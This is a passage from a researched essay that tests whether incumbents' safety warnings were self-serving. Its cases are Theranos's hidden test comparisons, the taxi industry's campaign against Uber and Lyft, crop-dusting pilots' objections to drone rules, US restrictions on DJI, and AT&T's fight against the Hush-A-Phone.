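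Errors in clotting tests can hurt patients because doctors use the results to set doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and a wrong dose can cause a clot or a dangerous bleed. Theranos told CMS that it had acted on a problem with these tests on 25 September 2015, but it didn't begin issuing corrected reports until 10 November. CMS found no explanation for the delay of more than six weeks.

In May 2016 the Journal reported that Theranos had voided two years of Edison results. Simply Statistics' *Update on Theranos* (2016) mentions a doctor who sent a patient to the emergency room because of abnormal Theranos results, but the corrected report was normal. CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate that summer and barred Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. The company closed in 2018.

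### How Theranos avoided a comparison

Anyone can check a new blood test by taking two samples from the same person, sending one to the new machine and one to an established laboratory, and comparing the results. This doesn't require seeing inside the machine, so trade secrets are a poor reason to refuse the comparison.

Theranos could also have afforded to have an outside laboratory run the same 22 tests once for 60 people. Even at a generous $50 per test, this would have cost 60 × 22 × $50, or $66,000. Theranos had raised about 6,000 times as much.

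Theranos had already made such comparisons. US laboratories must take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends them samples and grades their answers. Theranos staff ran some of these samples on both Edisons and conventional machines, and the results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a prostate cancer test. The company's president, Sunny Balwani, ordered staff to report only the conventional machines' results, according to the Journal's account, quoted in BioSpace's *Theranos Continues to Battle Wall Street Journal Critics*.

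Proficiency testing was supposed to catch bad results, but after that order the graders were checking machines made by other companies while patients were still getting results from the Edison. Theranos's general counsel told Parloff that the company's method was "common practice in the lab industry" and that no regulator had ever objected. But Theranos had kept the gap out of its reports, so regulators could hardly have objected to it.

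Theranos instead pointed the public to a decision by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in July 2015 had cleared the company's finger-stick test for herpes simplex 1, a common virus. Theranos cited the clearance in its October statement to answer claims that its proprietary systems didn't work. The clearance was evidence that the system could perform that test. But the herpes test detects antibodies and gives a yes-or-no answer, while a cholesterol or vitamin D test has to measure an amount accurately. One success is also weak evidence that a menu of more than 200 tests works, especially when the company chose which result to publicise.

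The statement also mentioned almost 130 "pre-submissions" to the FDA. Companies use these to ask for advice before they apply, so they are not evidence that a test works.

Theranos also made offers that sounded more open. It had invited the Journal to try its devices and compare the results with those of other laboratories, but the paper declined. Holmes also said she had asked the Cleveland Clinic, a respected research hospital, to run a comparison, but the clinic had not begun by late January 2016. By then, Theranos had been selling tests for about two years. A safe company might have made the same offers, but it would also have had its own comparisons to publish.

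### The convictions and the verdict

In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, on three counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy. It acquitted her on all the counts that concerned patients and could not agree on three others. The patient counts required proof that she schemed to cheat patients out of their money, so the acquittals don't show that the tests were accurate. That July a separate jury convicted Balwani on every count, including those concerning patients. A judge sentenced Holmes to just over 11 years. She is still in prison and has approval to move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026).

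The critics had mostly asked Theranos to publish its data and show that its results were accurate. It would be hard to argue that the federal rules existed to keep Theranos out, since other laboratories could mostly meet them. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reports that only 95 of more than 17,000 inspected laboratories had failed in the category where CMS found immediate jeopardy. Theranos also said that it favoured FDA regulation of laboratory tests.

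Proficiency testing did have a serious gap, because it relied on laboratories to treat the graders' samples like patients' samples. Theranos didn't, and it took insiders to reveal this. But proper comparisons would have exposed the errors of Theranos's Edison device before patients relied on it. The danger was real, which refutes the accusation that the safety warnings were just incumbents protecting their market.

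## Uber, Lyft and the taxi industry

Uber and Lyft run phone apps that match passengers with drivers who use their own cars, a service known as ridesharing. Uber began in 2010 with professional chauffeurs. Lyft signed up ordinary car owners in 2012, and Uber soon did the same. Taxi companies made four claims about these drivers, each of which needs its own evidence: that they had passed weaker background checks, that they often drove without valid insurance, that they would assault passengers, and that they would cause crashes.

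### What taxi owners had to lose

Many American cities limit the number of taxis by requiring each to have a permit, called a medallion. New York City capped the number in 1937 and had about 13,600 medallions in 2014. Because the city rarely issued new ones, anyone who wanted to run a taxi usually had to buy or rent a medallion from an existing owner. A medallion's price reflected how much owners expected to earn in a market that few others could enter.

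A New York taxi medallion cost about $200,000 in 2002 and more than $1 million in 2014. By 2018, buyers were paying less than $200,000, so someone who had bought at the peak could lose over $800,000. Uber's cars didn't need medallions because passengers booked them through an app instead of hailing them on the street, and the city did not then limit the number of such cars.

Uber was only one cause of the crash in medallion prices. A 2019 New York Times investigation found that reckless lending had pushed prices up while drivers' incomes barely changed, so prices would probably have fallen even without Uber. Medallion owners still had a lot to gain from forcing Uber out.

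In 2014 Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called his opponent "the Big Taxi cartel" and accused it of using political influence to restrict competition. He was right that the taxi industry wanted to restrict competition. The main taxi trade association in the United States was running a campaign called "Who's Driving You?", which publicised assaults and crashes involving ridesharing drivers.

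### Insurance, waiting times and minimum fares

The insurance warning was correct. Ordinary car insurance usually doesn't cover people who drive for money. Uber insured its drivers while they were carrying a passenger or on the way to one, but not fully while they waited for a request with the app open. On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver in San Francisco who was between rides hit and killed six-year-old Sofia Liu. Uber said he had not been providing its service at the time.

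In March 2014 Uber announced extra insurance for the time drivers spend waiting for a ride request, and later that year California passed a law requiring such coverage. The law raised Uber's costs, which suited the taxi companies, but it also helped ensure that people hurt in a crash could get compensation. Uber kept operating in California under the law.

Other rules did not address a danger. In 2012 the council of Washington, DC, considered a minimum fare of about $15 for cars booked through Uber, five times the starting fare of a taxi. The proposal's stated purpose was to stop these cars from competing directly with taxis. The council dropped it after Uber's customers protested.

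France required app-based chauffeurs to wait 15 minutes between a booking and a pickup, even if the car was around the corner. The wait didn't make the driver or the car safer, and it could leave a passenger standing on the street late at night. France's highest administrative court suspended the rule in February 2014, about a month after it took effect.

Limits on the number of cars are harder to judge. Barcelona allowed only one ridesharing licence for every 30 taxi licences. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that protecting taxi companies' income could not justify such a limit. New York stopped issuing most new ridesharing licences in 2018, but cited traffic congestion and drivers' low pay. A cap could also prevent crashes if extra cars cause them, but it would protect taxi owners either way.

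### The fingerprint vote in Austin

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, voted to require fingerprint checks for ridesharing drivers, as it already did for taxi drivers. Uber and Lyft used private companies that searched for criminal records by name and other personal details. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million campaigning for a ballot measure to replace the council's rules. In May 2016, 56% of voters rejected the measure, and both companies left the city two days later.

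Smaller ridesharing companies soon replaced Uber and Lyft and fingerprinted their drivers. Uber also continued to operate in New York, where the city fingerprints ridesharing drivers. Ridesharing was therefore possible under the rule, but the rule burdened Uber and Lyft more than taxi companies. Each driver has to complete the check once, whether they then work five hours a week or fifty. Ridesharing depends on many part-time drivers, and some of them will not bother.

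How much safety the rule would have bought depends on what fingerprints reveal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, compared the two methods in GAO's *Ridesharing and Taxi Safety* (2024):

| | FBI fingerprint check | Private name-based check |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the person | Reliable, even if the applicant gives a false name | May confuse people or miss an alias |
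| Records searched | The same databases for every applicant | Varies from one company to another |
| Main gaps | Arrests where police took no fingerprints, and cases with no recorded outcome | Records the company cannot find or match |
| Speed | Minutes, or much longer if a record is incomplete | Minutes to a week |

The missing outcomes can also hurt innocent people. A fingerprint search may show that police arrested someone but not that a court acquitted them. Some people GAO interviewed suggested running both checks, since each can find records that the other misses.

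Neither method reveals what a driver will do later. Uber repeats its checks every year and monitors for new criminal records, which had led it to remove more than 185,000 drivers by the time of its third safety report. For drivers who commit their first recorded crime after joining, these continuing checks probably matter more than the choice of method.

But the companies' own screening also failed in some cases. GAO's *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026) reports that Colorado officials looked at a random sample of ridesharing drivers in 2017 and found that some had passed despite disqualifying criminal histories. One ridesharing company, and the firm that ran checks for another, then agreed to check all active drivers in the state every year.

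The taxi industry's case for fingerprinting was reasonable but unproven. GAO cites a 2016 report that found no empirical studies of whether fingerprint checks protect passengers. Texas overrode Austin's fingerprinting rule in 2017 with a state law that requires background checks but not fingerprints, and Uber and Lyft returned to the city. By the end of 2023, 45 states and Washington, DC, required criminal checks for ridesharing drivers, but only three required fingerprints in at least some cases.

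### Whether ridesharing caused more road deaths

Uber's first safety report seemed to counter the warning about crashes. In 2017 and 2018, 107 of the 74,033 people killed on US roads died in crashes involving an Uber vehicle, and KQED reports that Uber's death rate per mile was about half the national rate. The comparison favours Uber because its drivers work mostly in cities, where cars move more slowly than on rural highways. The journalist Seth Rosenfeld criticised Uber, Lyft and state regulators for keeping other accident records secret.

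The figures also leave out ridesharing's effect on everyone else. A drunk person who takes an Uber home instead of driving may avoid a fatal crash. But ridesharing also puts more cars on the road when passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, or when drivers circle between fares. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to compare total road deaths with how many there would have been without ridesharing.

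Uber reached different parts of California at different times. *Show Me the Way to Go Home* (Greenwood and Wattal, 2017) compared the change in deaths where it had arrived with the change over the same period where it hadn't. *Uber and Metropolitan Traffic Fatalities in the United States* (Brazil and Kirk, 2016) and *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) also used arrival dates, but in cities across the country.

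Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, obtained data from Uber on how many rides people actually took each month in each census tract, an area of a few thousand residents. The four studies reached conflicting results:

| Study | Area and period | Measure of ridesharing | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and Wattal | California, 2009–2014 | Arrival of UberX, the cheaper service | Alcohol-related: down 3.6% to 5.6% |
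| Brazil and Kirk | 100 large US metropolitan areas, 2005–2014 | Arrival of Uber | No clear change in total or drunk-driving deaths |
| Barrios, Hochberg and Yi | US cities, 2001–2016 | Arrival of ridesharing | Total: up about 3% |
| Anderson and Davis | US census tracts | Number of Uber rides | Alcohol-related: down 6.1%; total: down 4.0% |

In a city with 100 road deaths a year, these estimates range from about three more deaths to four fewer. Effects this small are easy to confuse with the effects of other changes. Ridesharing spread while the US economy was recovering and more people were getting smartphones, and both may have affected road deaths. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi tried to account for such changes. They also found that people drove more after ridesharing arrived, which could explain an increase in deaths.

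The largest difference between the studies is how they measured ridesharing. A study based on the date Uber arrived doesn't distinguish a city where Uber carries one trip in a thousand from one where it carries one in twenty, or a district full of bars from a suburb where hardly anyone uses the app. Anderson and Davis found that Uber's availability explained less than 3% of the variation in ridesharing between census tracts. Their results were inconsistent and statistically insignificant when they used arrival dates. When they used ride data, they found a fall in deaths, mainly at night and on weekends.

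Uber supplied the study's data, so other researchers can't easily repeat the analysis. People also don't take rides at random, and a neighbourhood where ridesharing grows quickly may be changing in other ways that affect crashes. Less drunk driving can't explain the whole 4% fall in road deaths. Alcohol plays a part in only about three in ten US road deaths, so a 6.1% fall in those deaths would reduce the total by just under 2%. The rest would have to come from other crashes, such as those involving tired drivers.

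The 107 deaths give another reason to doubt a large increase. They made up about 0.14% of all road deaths, so crashes involving Uber cars could explain only a small part of a 3% rise. Most of the rise would have to come from heavier traffic or from crashes that Uber's count left out. A fall is easier to explain, since it would come from crashes prevented when people left their own cars at home. The evidence therefore leans towards fewer deaths and does not support the taxi industry's warning about crashes.

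### Reports of sexual assault

The warning about assaults has much stronger support. Uber's first safety report counted 2,936 reports of serious sexual assault in the United States in 2017 and 3,045 in 2018, according to DW's *Uber* (2019). Uber then reported 3,824 for 2019 and 2020 together. Its third report counted 1,080 for 2021 and 1,637 for 2022, according to GAO. These counts include assaults on both drivers and passengers. Much of the fall came from people taking far fewer rides during the pandemic, but Uber says the rate per trip also fell by 44% between 2017 and 2022.

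The five figures add up to 12,522. *Uber’s Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), published in The New York Times in August 2025, reported that sealed court records showed 400,181 Uber trips in the same six years had led to reports of sexual assault or sexual misconduct, or almost one every eight minutes. Uber had published data on only five of the 21 categories it tracked. The others included masturbation and threats of sexual violence, as well as staring and flirting.

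Uber replied the same day. Hannah Nilles, the company's head of safety for the Americas, pointed out in *Uber's record on safety is clear* (2025) that most of the reports didn't involve physical contact, that Uber hadn't audited most of them, and that some came from people who wanted a refund. She also noted that Americans took 6.3 billion Uber trips in those years, so only about one trip in 16,000 led to such a report.

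These are fair points, but they don't make the problem small. Nilles told The New York Times that about 75% of the reports were "less serious". The remaining quarter is about 100,000, eight times as many as Uber had published. She also wrote in her post that the most serious reports came from one trip in 5 million. That figure must cover only some of the five published categories, because 12,522 reports in 6.3 billion trips is about one in 500,000. False reports inflate the count, but Uber's own employees acknowledged that many victims never report an assault.

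According to Steel, Uber had found that attacks tended to happen late at night and on weekends, after pickups near bars. It left these patterns out of its safety reports, and an internal presentation warned that publishing the times could reduce the number of users at busy hours. Uber says it feared that people would drive drunk or walk home instead. That risk is real, given the evidence on road deaths, but passengers could have used the information to take precautions, such as travelling with a friend.

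The company's research also suggests that fingerprinting would have missed many dangerous drivers. It found that most offenders, whether drivers or passengers, had low ratings and earlier complaints of sexual misconduct. A complaint made only to Uber doesn't appear in any criminal database. In December 2023, for instance, a woman in Houston reported that her driver had raped her. Two earlier passengers had complained to Uber that he had made inappropriate comments. The trip should have taken 22 minutes but lasted about five hours, and she did not respond to three automated attempts to contact her.

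In 2018 Uber began testing a system that estimated the risk of pairing each driver and passenger. In Los Angeles, it correctly predicted 15% of sexual assaults. Uber later used the system across the country, and Nilles credits it with reducing the rate of reports by 10%. But an internal document from 2024 noted that Uber still sent drivers on trips the system had marked as high-risk. Nilles replied that the system can't reliably predict what will happen on a single trip, and that blocking every late-night request from a bar would leave people stranded.

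In 2017, Uber employees concluded that putting cheap cameras in cars would be feasible and would reduce misconduct. The company decided not to require them, largely because doing so could make drivers look like employees instead of independent contractors, who cost Uber much less. Nilles says that privacy and practical problems mattered just as much. GAO cites a 2013 study in which cities that required cameras in taxis had a threefold reduction in killings of taxi drivers, compared with cities that didn't. That study didn't measure assaults on passengers, but it is more direct evidence of a safety benefit than GAO found for fingerprinting.

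### What the juries decided

More than 3,000 passengers have sued Uber over sexual assault or harassment by drivers. By the end of April 2026, juries had decided three of these cases:

- **San Francisco, September 2025.** The jury found that Uber had been negligent about safety, but that its negligence was not a substantial factor in the harm to the passenger, so Uber did not have to pay. Carrier Management (2025) reports that this was the first of more than 500 cases in the California state courts.
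- **Phoenix, February 2026.** A federal jury awarded $8.5 million to a woman who said her driver had raped her. It held Uber responsible because the driver appeared to be acting for the company, but did not find Uber negligent or its safety systems defective, according to Fortune (2026).
- **Charlotte, April 2026.** A federal jury awarded $5,000 to a woman whose driver had grabbed her inner thigh. It found that he had committed battery, not sexual assault.

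In the Charlotte case, the judge had already ruled that Uber was a "common carrier" under North Carolina law, a business that offers transport to the public and owes its passengers special protection. McAvoy (2026) explains in *Uber hit with $5,000 jury verdict for driver’s creepy behavior* that this made Uber liable for what the driver did, so the jury mainly had to decide whether the attack had happened. Uber said it would appeal both awards. It later settled another federal case just before opening statements, according to Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*.

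The verdicts are stronger evidence about who should pay for an assault than about how common assaults are. Only the San Francisco jury found Uber's precautions inadequate, and the Phoenix jury rejected that claim. Still, unlike a fingerprint rule, liability gives Uber a reason to reduce assaults by whatever method works best. Taxi companies in many states have long had a common carrier's duties, so applying those duties to Uber also treats the two more equally. Florida and Texas have exempted ridesharing companies from this liability.

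### The missing taxi figures

None of these numbers shows that Uber was more dangerous than a taxi. For its 2026 study, GAO asked four taxi companies for data and found that none published figures on assaults, though two gave it some privately. The larger of the two, zTrip, which operates in 39 cities, counted three verified sexual assaults from 2021 to 2025. But it didn't give a rate per trip, and its count of verified assaults isn't comparable with Uber's count of reports.

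Police data don't settle the question either. From 2023 to 2025, Chicago police recorded ten sexual assaults and 85 physical assaults connected with ridesharing, compared with no sexual assaults and 14 physical assaults connected with taxis. If ridesharing cars made ten trips for every taxi trip and both were equally risky, ten sexual assaults in ridesharing would correspond to one in taxis, so finding none would be weak evidence that taxis are safer. With the same ratio of trips, the rate of physical assaults per trip would be about 65% higher in taxis. Los Angeles police data have no code for taxi drivers suspected of assault.

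Taxi companies therefore couldn't show that their passengers were safer, and Uber can't support its claim to be "one of the safest ways to get from A to B". If taxi companies had good figures showing a much lower rate of assault, they had a strong reason to publish them during their campaign against Uber. The fact that they didn't is only weak evidence that their rate wasn't much lower, because two of the four companies didn't keep a database of assaults. Uber and Lyft deserve some credit for publishing any figures, but they too refused GAO's request for more recent ones. Uber told GAO it will publish its next safety report by the end of 2026.

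Passengers choosing between a taxi and an Uber need to know how the two compare on assaults, but a city can decide whether to require better protection without knowing this. Thousands of serious assaults are worth preventing even if taxis are just as bad, and in that case the city should apply the same rule to both. Uber was right that taxi owners were defending their market, and minimum fares and compulsory waits did little except protect it. But the gap in Uber's insurance and the assaults were real, and pointing to the taxi industry's motives didn't answer either warning.

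## Drones, crop-dusting pilots and rival manufacturers

About 1,560 American companies spray crops from crewed aircraft. They average six employees and two aircraft each, and together they treat about 28% of US cropland each season. Drones now compete for this work. In early 2025, a drone operator that wanted to stop filing notices before its flights cited the "significant cost savings" of replacing crewed aircraft, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA, 2025). NAAA represents the companies and pilots who would lose that work.

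The association also represents 1,082 drone operators, so its interests are mixed. NAAA's *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) list 35 responses it sent to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) between 2020 and 2025 about drone operators' requests for exemptions from the rules. When an association raises safety concerns this often, regulators learn little from hearing them again. But only 14 of the 35 requests concerned spraying. Others were for package delivery, pipeline inspection and light shows, which take no work from crop dusters. NAAA had little reason to respond to those if it cared only about its market.

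### Why pilots cannot rely on seeing a drone

Crop dusters fly in the same low airspace as drones, most of which must stay below 400 feet. Mississippi State University analysed flight logs donated by spraying companies and found that the aircraft averaged 38 feet above the ground during their passes and turns.

In 2016 the FAA advised pilots that an average person needs 12.5 seconds to react to another aircraft. At 145 mph, a common spraying speed, a plane covers half a mile in that time. At that distance, a drone 18 inches wide looks about as big as a match head 17 feet away. A drone on a collision course also stays at the same point in the windscreen, so no movement catches the pilot's eye. NAAA cites a model from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in which a pilot at this speed has less than a 10% chance of spotting even a large drone in time, and almost no chance with a small one.

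The drone's operator therefore has to do most of the avoiding. An operator standing beside the field can do this fairly easily, since a crop duster is large and loud, but it is much harder for one who is miles away and depends on the drone's equipment.

### Near misses, bird strikes and actual collisions

Earlier warnings about drones had exaggerated the number of close calls. In August 2015 the FAA released 764 reports of drone sightings, after announcing that pilots' reports of close calls were soaring. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobbyists, found that only 27 of them, or 3.5%, explicitly described a near miss.

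The academy had its own interest, because its members wanted to avoid tighter rules. A pilot can also have a close call without using those words. Later that year, researchers at Bard College applied a broader definition to 921 reports and counted 327 close encounters, or 36%, so most of the reports were not near misses by either count. Pilots had taken evasive action in 28 cases.

In 2016 Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, used FAA records of bird strikes to estimate the danger drones pose to aircraft. About 10 billion birds share US airspace, and Dourado and Hammond assumed that a two-kilogram drone would hit aircraft about as often as a bird does. They calculated that drones would cause one damaging collision for every 1.87 million years of combined flight time, and one that hurt someone on board an aircraft for every 187 million years.

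Many drones fly at once, however, so those years add up quickly. FAA forecasts quoted in GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) put the US fleet at nearly 3 million. If 3 million drones each flew 100 hours a year, which is probably generous, they would reach 1.87 million years of flight in about 55 years. The estimate therefore predicts one damaging collision every 55 years or so. The United States had at least three in less than eight years, and Canada had another:

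| Date and place | Crewed aircraft | Drone operator | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017, New York | Army Black Hawk helicopter | Hobbyist | Dented rotor blade |
| September 2020, Los Angeles | Police helicopter | Hobbyist | Damaged nose and antenna; emergency landing |
| August 2021, near Toronto | Cessna 172 | Police force | Damaged engine cowling and propeller |
| January 2025, Los Angeles | Firefighting plane | Hobbyist | Hole in wing; out of service for days |

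The comparison with birds has several weaknesses that help explain the gap. Birds try to avoid aircraft, while a drone does so only if its operator or software detects them. People fly drones towards fires and police operations, which also attract low-flying aircraft. Drones contain hard motors and batteries, and an FAA-funded group of universities found in simulations that drones do more damage than birds of the same weight. An average over all air traffic is also a poor guide to the risk for planes that work at 38 feet.

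Nobody died in these four collisions, and none of the aircraft was spraying crops. The danger is real, but serious collisions have been rare so far. In the 2017 and 2025 cases the operators could not see their drones, which supports the pilots' concern about flights beyond the operator's sight. But both men were breaking the rules, and neither drone had equipment for detecting other aircraft.

AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* reports that 20% of spraying companies told NAAA they had had at least one unsafe encounter with a drone in 2025, up from 16% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. A rise is plausible, given how quickly drone use is growing, but an interested party collected the figure, AVweb gives no sample size, and each respondent decides what counts as unsafe. After the experience of 2015, it would be unwise to treat 20% as a rate of near misses.

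### The Hylio exemption

Hylio, a Texas maker of spraying drones, asked the FAA to let one person fly up to three of them at once, at night and without a second person watching the sky. NAAA objected that this would endanger its pilots. The FAA concluded that the change would not reduce safety and granted the exemption in March 2024. Within four months, more than 200 other operators had asked for the same exemption, according to NAAA's *UAS "Advanced Operations" Exemptions* (2024).

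The FAA has no spraying business to protect, so its finding deserves more weight than NAAA's objection. The exemption also kept the requirement that the operator be able to see the drones. But the finding is a prediction that the FAA made before most of these flights took place, and nobody has published a collision rate for operators who use the exemption. NAAA says that many of these operators do not know or follow the exemption's conditions. Without accident figures or independent inspections, there is too little evidence to judge the risk of collision.

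NAAA's objection to the procedure is stronger. Once the FAA has granted one exemption, it can give similar applicants the same permission without asking for public comment, so a decision about one company works like a general rule. In July, NAAA (2026) opposed a request from Seneca, a firefighting company, to let one person fly five drones out of sight and without an observer. One of the models weighs 450 pounds. Seneca had filed its safety case confidentially, so the pilots who would share the air could not check it. The FAA could still check it, whereas Theranos withheld its comparisons from everyone.

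### Who has to give way

Small drones must currently give way to all other aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, that would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight and, in some places, give drones priority over any crewed aircraft that wasn't broadcasting its position electronically. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, lists the exceptions, which include aircraft taking off or landing, busy controlled airspace and the most densely populated areas, but none of these helps a pilot over a remote field.

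The usual broadcasting equipment is called ADS-B, and planes that stay low and away from controlled airspace, as many crop dusters do, don't have to carry it. GAO found that the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for drone flights beyond the operator's sight by December 2025, and that most of the approved operations relied on ADS-B signals to detect other aircraft. A drone that depends on these signals cannot detect a plane that doesn't send them. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can, but some of the people GAO interviewed said extra equipment adds weight, which can itself affect safety.

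This independently supports NAAA's warning, because GAO has no stake in crop spraying. The proposal would also make the pilot, who usually can't see the drone, responsible for avoiding a collision.

The proposal is even harder to defend in what the FAA calls shielded areas, within 50 feet of power lines, railway tracks and similar structures. The FAA assumes that few aircraft fly there, but a University of North Dakota study it sponsored found that crop dusters regularly pass within 25 feet of power lines as they enter and leave fields. In a position paper in January, NAAA (2026) said that drones would have priority over every aircraft in these areas and predicted that the rule, if unchanged, "will result in fatalities". A month later it said that two sections of the proposal conflict. One would excuse the drone from giving way, while the other would give priority to a crewed aircraft broadcasting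 its position, so neither the pilot nor the drone's operator would expect to give way.

Pilots who don't spray crops have objected too. AOPA, which represents private pilots, and ALPA, an airline pilots' union, oppose the change, according to Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*. NBAA (2025), the business aviation association, has members who fly drones, some exclusively. It wants every aircraft to share its position so that drones can detect and avoid them all. These groups have interests of their own, such as avoiding the cost of new equipment, but they would not gain spraying work if drones became more expensive to fly.

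Crop dusters could remove much of the danger by carrying a device that broadcasts their position. In its *Comments* of February 2026, NAAA accepts cheap, portable devices and says one could be on sale about six months after the FAA approves a standard. Refusing to carry them would have made the crop dusters' warning look self-serving. NAAA still wants drones to have a second way of detecting aircraft, because a pilot whose device failed would lose priority over drones, possibly without knowing it.

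Some of NAAA's other requests are less clearly about collisions. In June 2026 NAAA (2026) joined associations from six other countries in calling for priority for crewed aircraft, electronic identification of drones, and compulsory licences and insurance for drone operators. The first two would directly help prevent collisions. Licensing could help if it taught operators the rules, and insurance would compensate victims. But licensing and insurance would also raise costs for new competitors, while established companies already pay for commercial pilots, inspections and aircraft maintenance.

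Part 108 is not yet in force. The FAA sent its final version to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, then missed Congress's deadline of 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The prediction of deaths is therefore untested, and the final rule may differ from the proposal. But low-flying pilots face a real danger from drones that cannot detect them. That danger refutes the accusation as far as collisions are concerned, even though crop dusters would also profit from stricter rules.

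### DJI and its American rivals

In the dispute over DJI, the warnings are about the market leader, a Chinese company that is the world's largest drone maker. DJI holds more than half of the US commercial market, according to *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. US officials and smaller American manufacturers have warned that the Chinese government could use DJI's drones to spy on Americans or could switch them off. DJI replied in December 2025 that these concerns were protectionist and not based on evidence.

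DJI's competitors did want protection. Skydio, a Californian drone maker, backed the American Security Drone Act, which Congress passed in 2023 to stop federal agencies from buying Chinese drones. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, testified to a House committee on competition with China in 2024. Hylio also stood to gain, and its chief executive, Arthur Erickson, told the Associated Press that DJI's departure would give American companies room to grow.

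The public evidence about DJI's security is mixed:

- **Exposed data.** In 2017 the researcher Kevin Finisterre found that DJI had left keys to its servers in publicly available code. They gave access to customers' flight logs and identity documents.
- **A risky app.** In 2020 the security firms Synacktiv and GRIMM reported that DJI's Android app collected information identifying users' phones and could install updates without going through Google's app store. They did not show that DJI had used this ability to spy.
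- **A favourable test.** The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested three DJI models in 2020 and found no evidence that they sent data to DJI or to China.
- **Legal pressure.** In 2024 two US agencies, including the FBI, warned that Chinese law can force companies to hand over data. They did not publish a case in which DJI had done so.

The first two findings show careless security, which is a danger to customers whoever built the drone. None of the four shows that DJI passed Americans' data to the Chinese government. The favourable test doesn't rule this out, because an update can change a drone's software after it. Critics of Chinese AI models make a similar argument about legal pressure.

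The Pentagon has also listed DJI as a Chinese military company since 2022. In August 2026 an appeals court found "no publicly stated rationale" for one of the grounds for the listing, that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. Godoy and Freifeld (2026) report in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* that the court rejected DJI's other arguments and sent the case back to a lower court, which may examine the classified evidence. That evidence may be stronger, but the case is about DJI's links to the Chinese military, so even a clear ruling might not settle whether its drones leak data.

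A law passed in December 2024 gave US security agencies a year to assess DJI's products, and said that DJI would go on a restricted list if none of them did. DJI repeatedly urged them to start, but no agency published a technical review. Because a review might not detect what a future update would do, DJI risked less by asking for one than OceanGate or Theranos would have. Even so, in this case the critics passed up a chance to produce evidence.

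### The ban on new foreign drones

On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) went further than that law required and stopped approving new models of drones and important drone parts made in any foreign country. Most devices that use radio need FCC approval before anyone can sell them in the United States. Even Erickson, who welcomed DJI's departure, objected to the breadth of the ban because American manufacturers buy parts from allied countries.

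The FCC later made exceptions for some drones, and in June 2026 it allowed new Chinese toy drones under strict limits, according to TechNews' *美 FCC 准中國新型玩具無人機進口，規格嚴格限制* (2026). In July, sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) reports, it proposed ending imports and sales of already approved drones from nine companies, including XAG, which makes spraying drones. People could keep flying the ones they owned. The same month, Moon's *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* (2026) reported that the agency also planned to act against companies suspected of relabelling DJI's products.

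The December ban is poorly suited to preventing spying. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that models approved before the ban can stay on sale. If DJI's drones are spying on Americans, the ones already in use can keep doing so, while a new model from a friendly country needs special permission. One of Yandle's clues to private influence was favourable treatment for existing producers. This ban favours domestic producers and burdens new foreign models whether or not they are secure. Keeping drones from high-risk suppliers away from military bases and power stations, or requiring them to work offline there, would address spying more directly.

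The ban makes more sense as a response to dependence on China. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio and cut off its battery supply, forcing the company to ration batteries to one per drone. This showed that China could disrupt even an American manufacturer. A protected home market may encourage companies to build drones and parts in the United States, but in the meantime police forces and farmers have less choice and may pay more.

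DJI's complaint of protectionism is therefore partly justified. The weaknesses in its software and the dependence on Chinese supplies were real, so the warnings were not just an excuse to protect American companies. There is too little public evidence to show whether DJI has helped the Chinese government spy. But a ban that covers new drones from every foreign country, while leaving approved DJI models on sale, does more to protect American manufacturers than to stop spying.

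## Telephone attachments and teeth whitening: warnings that did not hold up

The predictions about drones and crop dusters are still untested, but courts and regulators spent decades checking claims by the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) about other companies' equipment. In the early 1950s AT&T ran all long-distance telephone service in the United States and provided local service in areas with more than 80% of the country's telephones. It also supplied the telephones, which its subsidiary Western Electric made. AT&T could cut off customers who attached anything else to the line, a rule it said protected the network and the people who worked on it.

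### The Hush-A-Phone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear the caller. It had been on sale since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. Telephone companies told sellers and customers that the rules forbade it, and some distributors stopped selling it. The maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and seven years later the FCC sided with the telephone companies.

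The FCC agreed that the cup did no physical damage to telephone equipment. AT&T and the other companies had argued that the clumsy attachment would make people leave their telephones off the hook, but the FCC called this "largely conjectural". It upheld the ban because a caller who pressed the cup to his face for privacy sounded distorted and up to 13 decibels quieter at the other end. A 13-decibel drop cuts a sound's power to about a twentieth.

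Judge Bazelon, writing for a federal appeals court in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), overturned the decision. He pointed out that the muffled sound affected only the two people on the call. The telephone companies had described this private inconvenience as harm to the telephone system, yet they did not object to a caller muffling his voice by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece.

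Bazelon also thought the procedure was unfair. Telephone companies could sell their own attachments until the FCC stopped them, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission. In this case the FCC had taken more than four years to decide after hearing the final arguments. The telephone companies gained from that delay even though they eventually lost.

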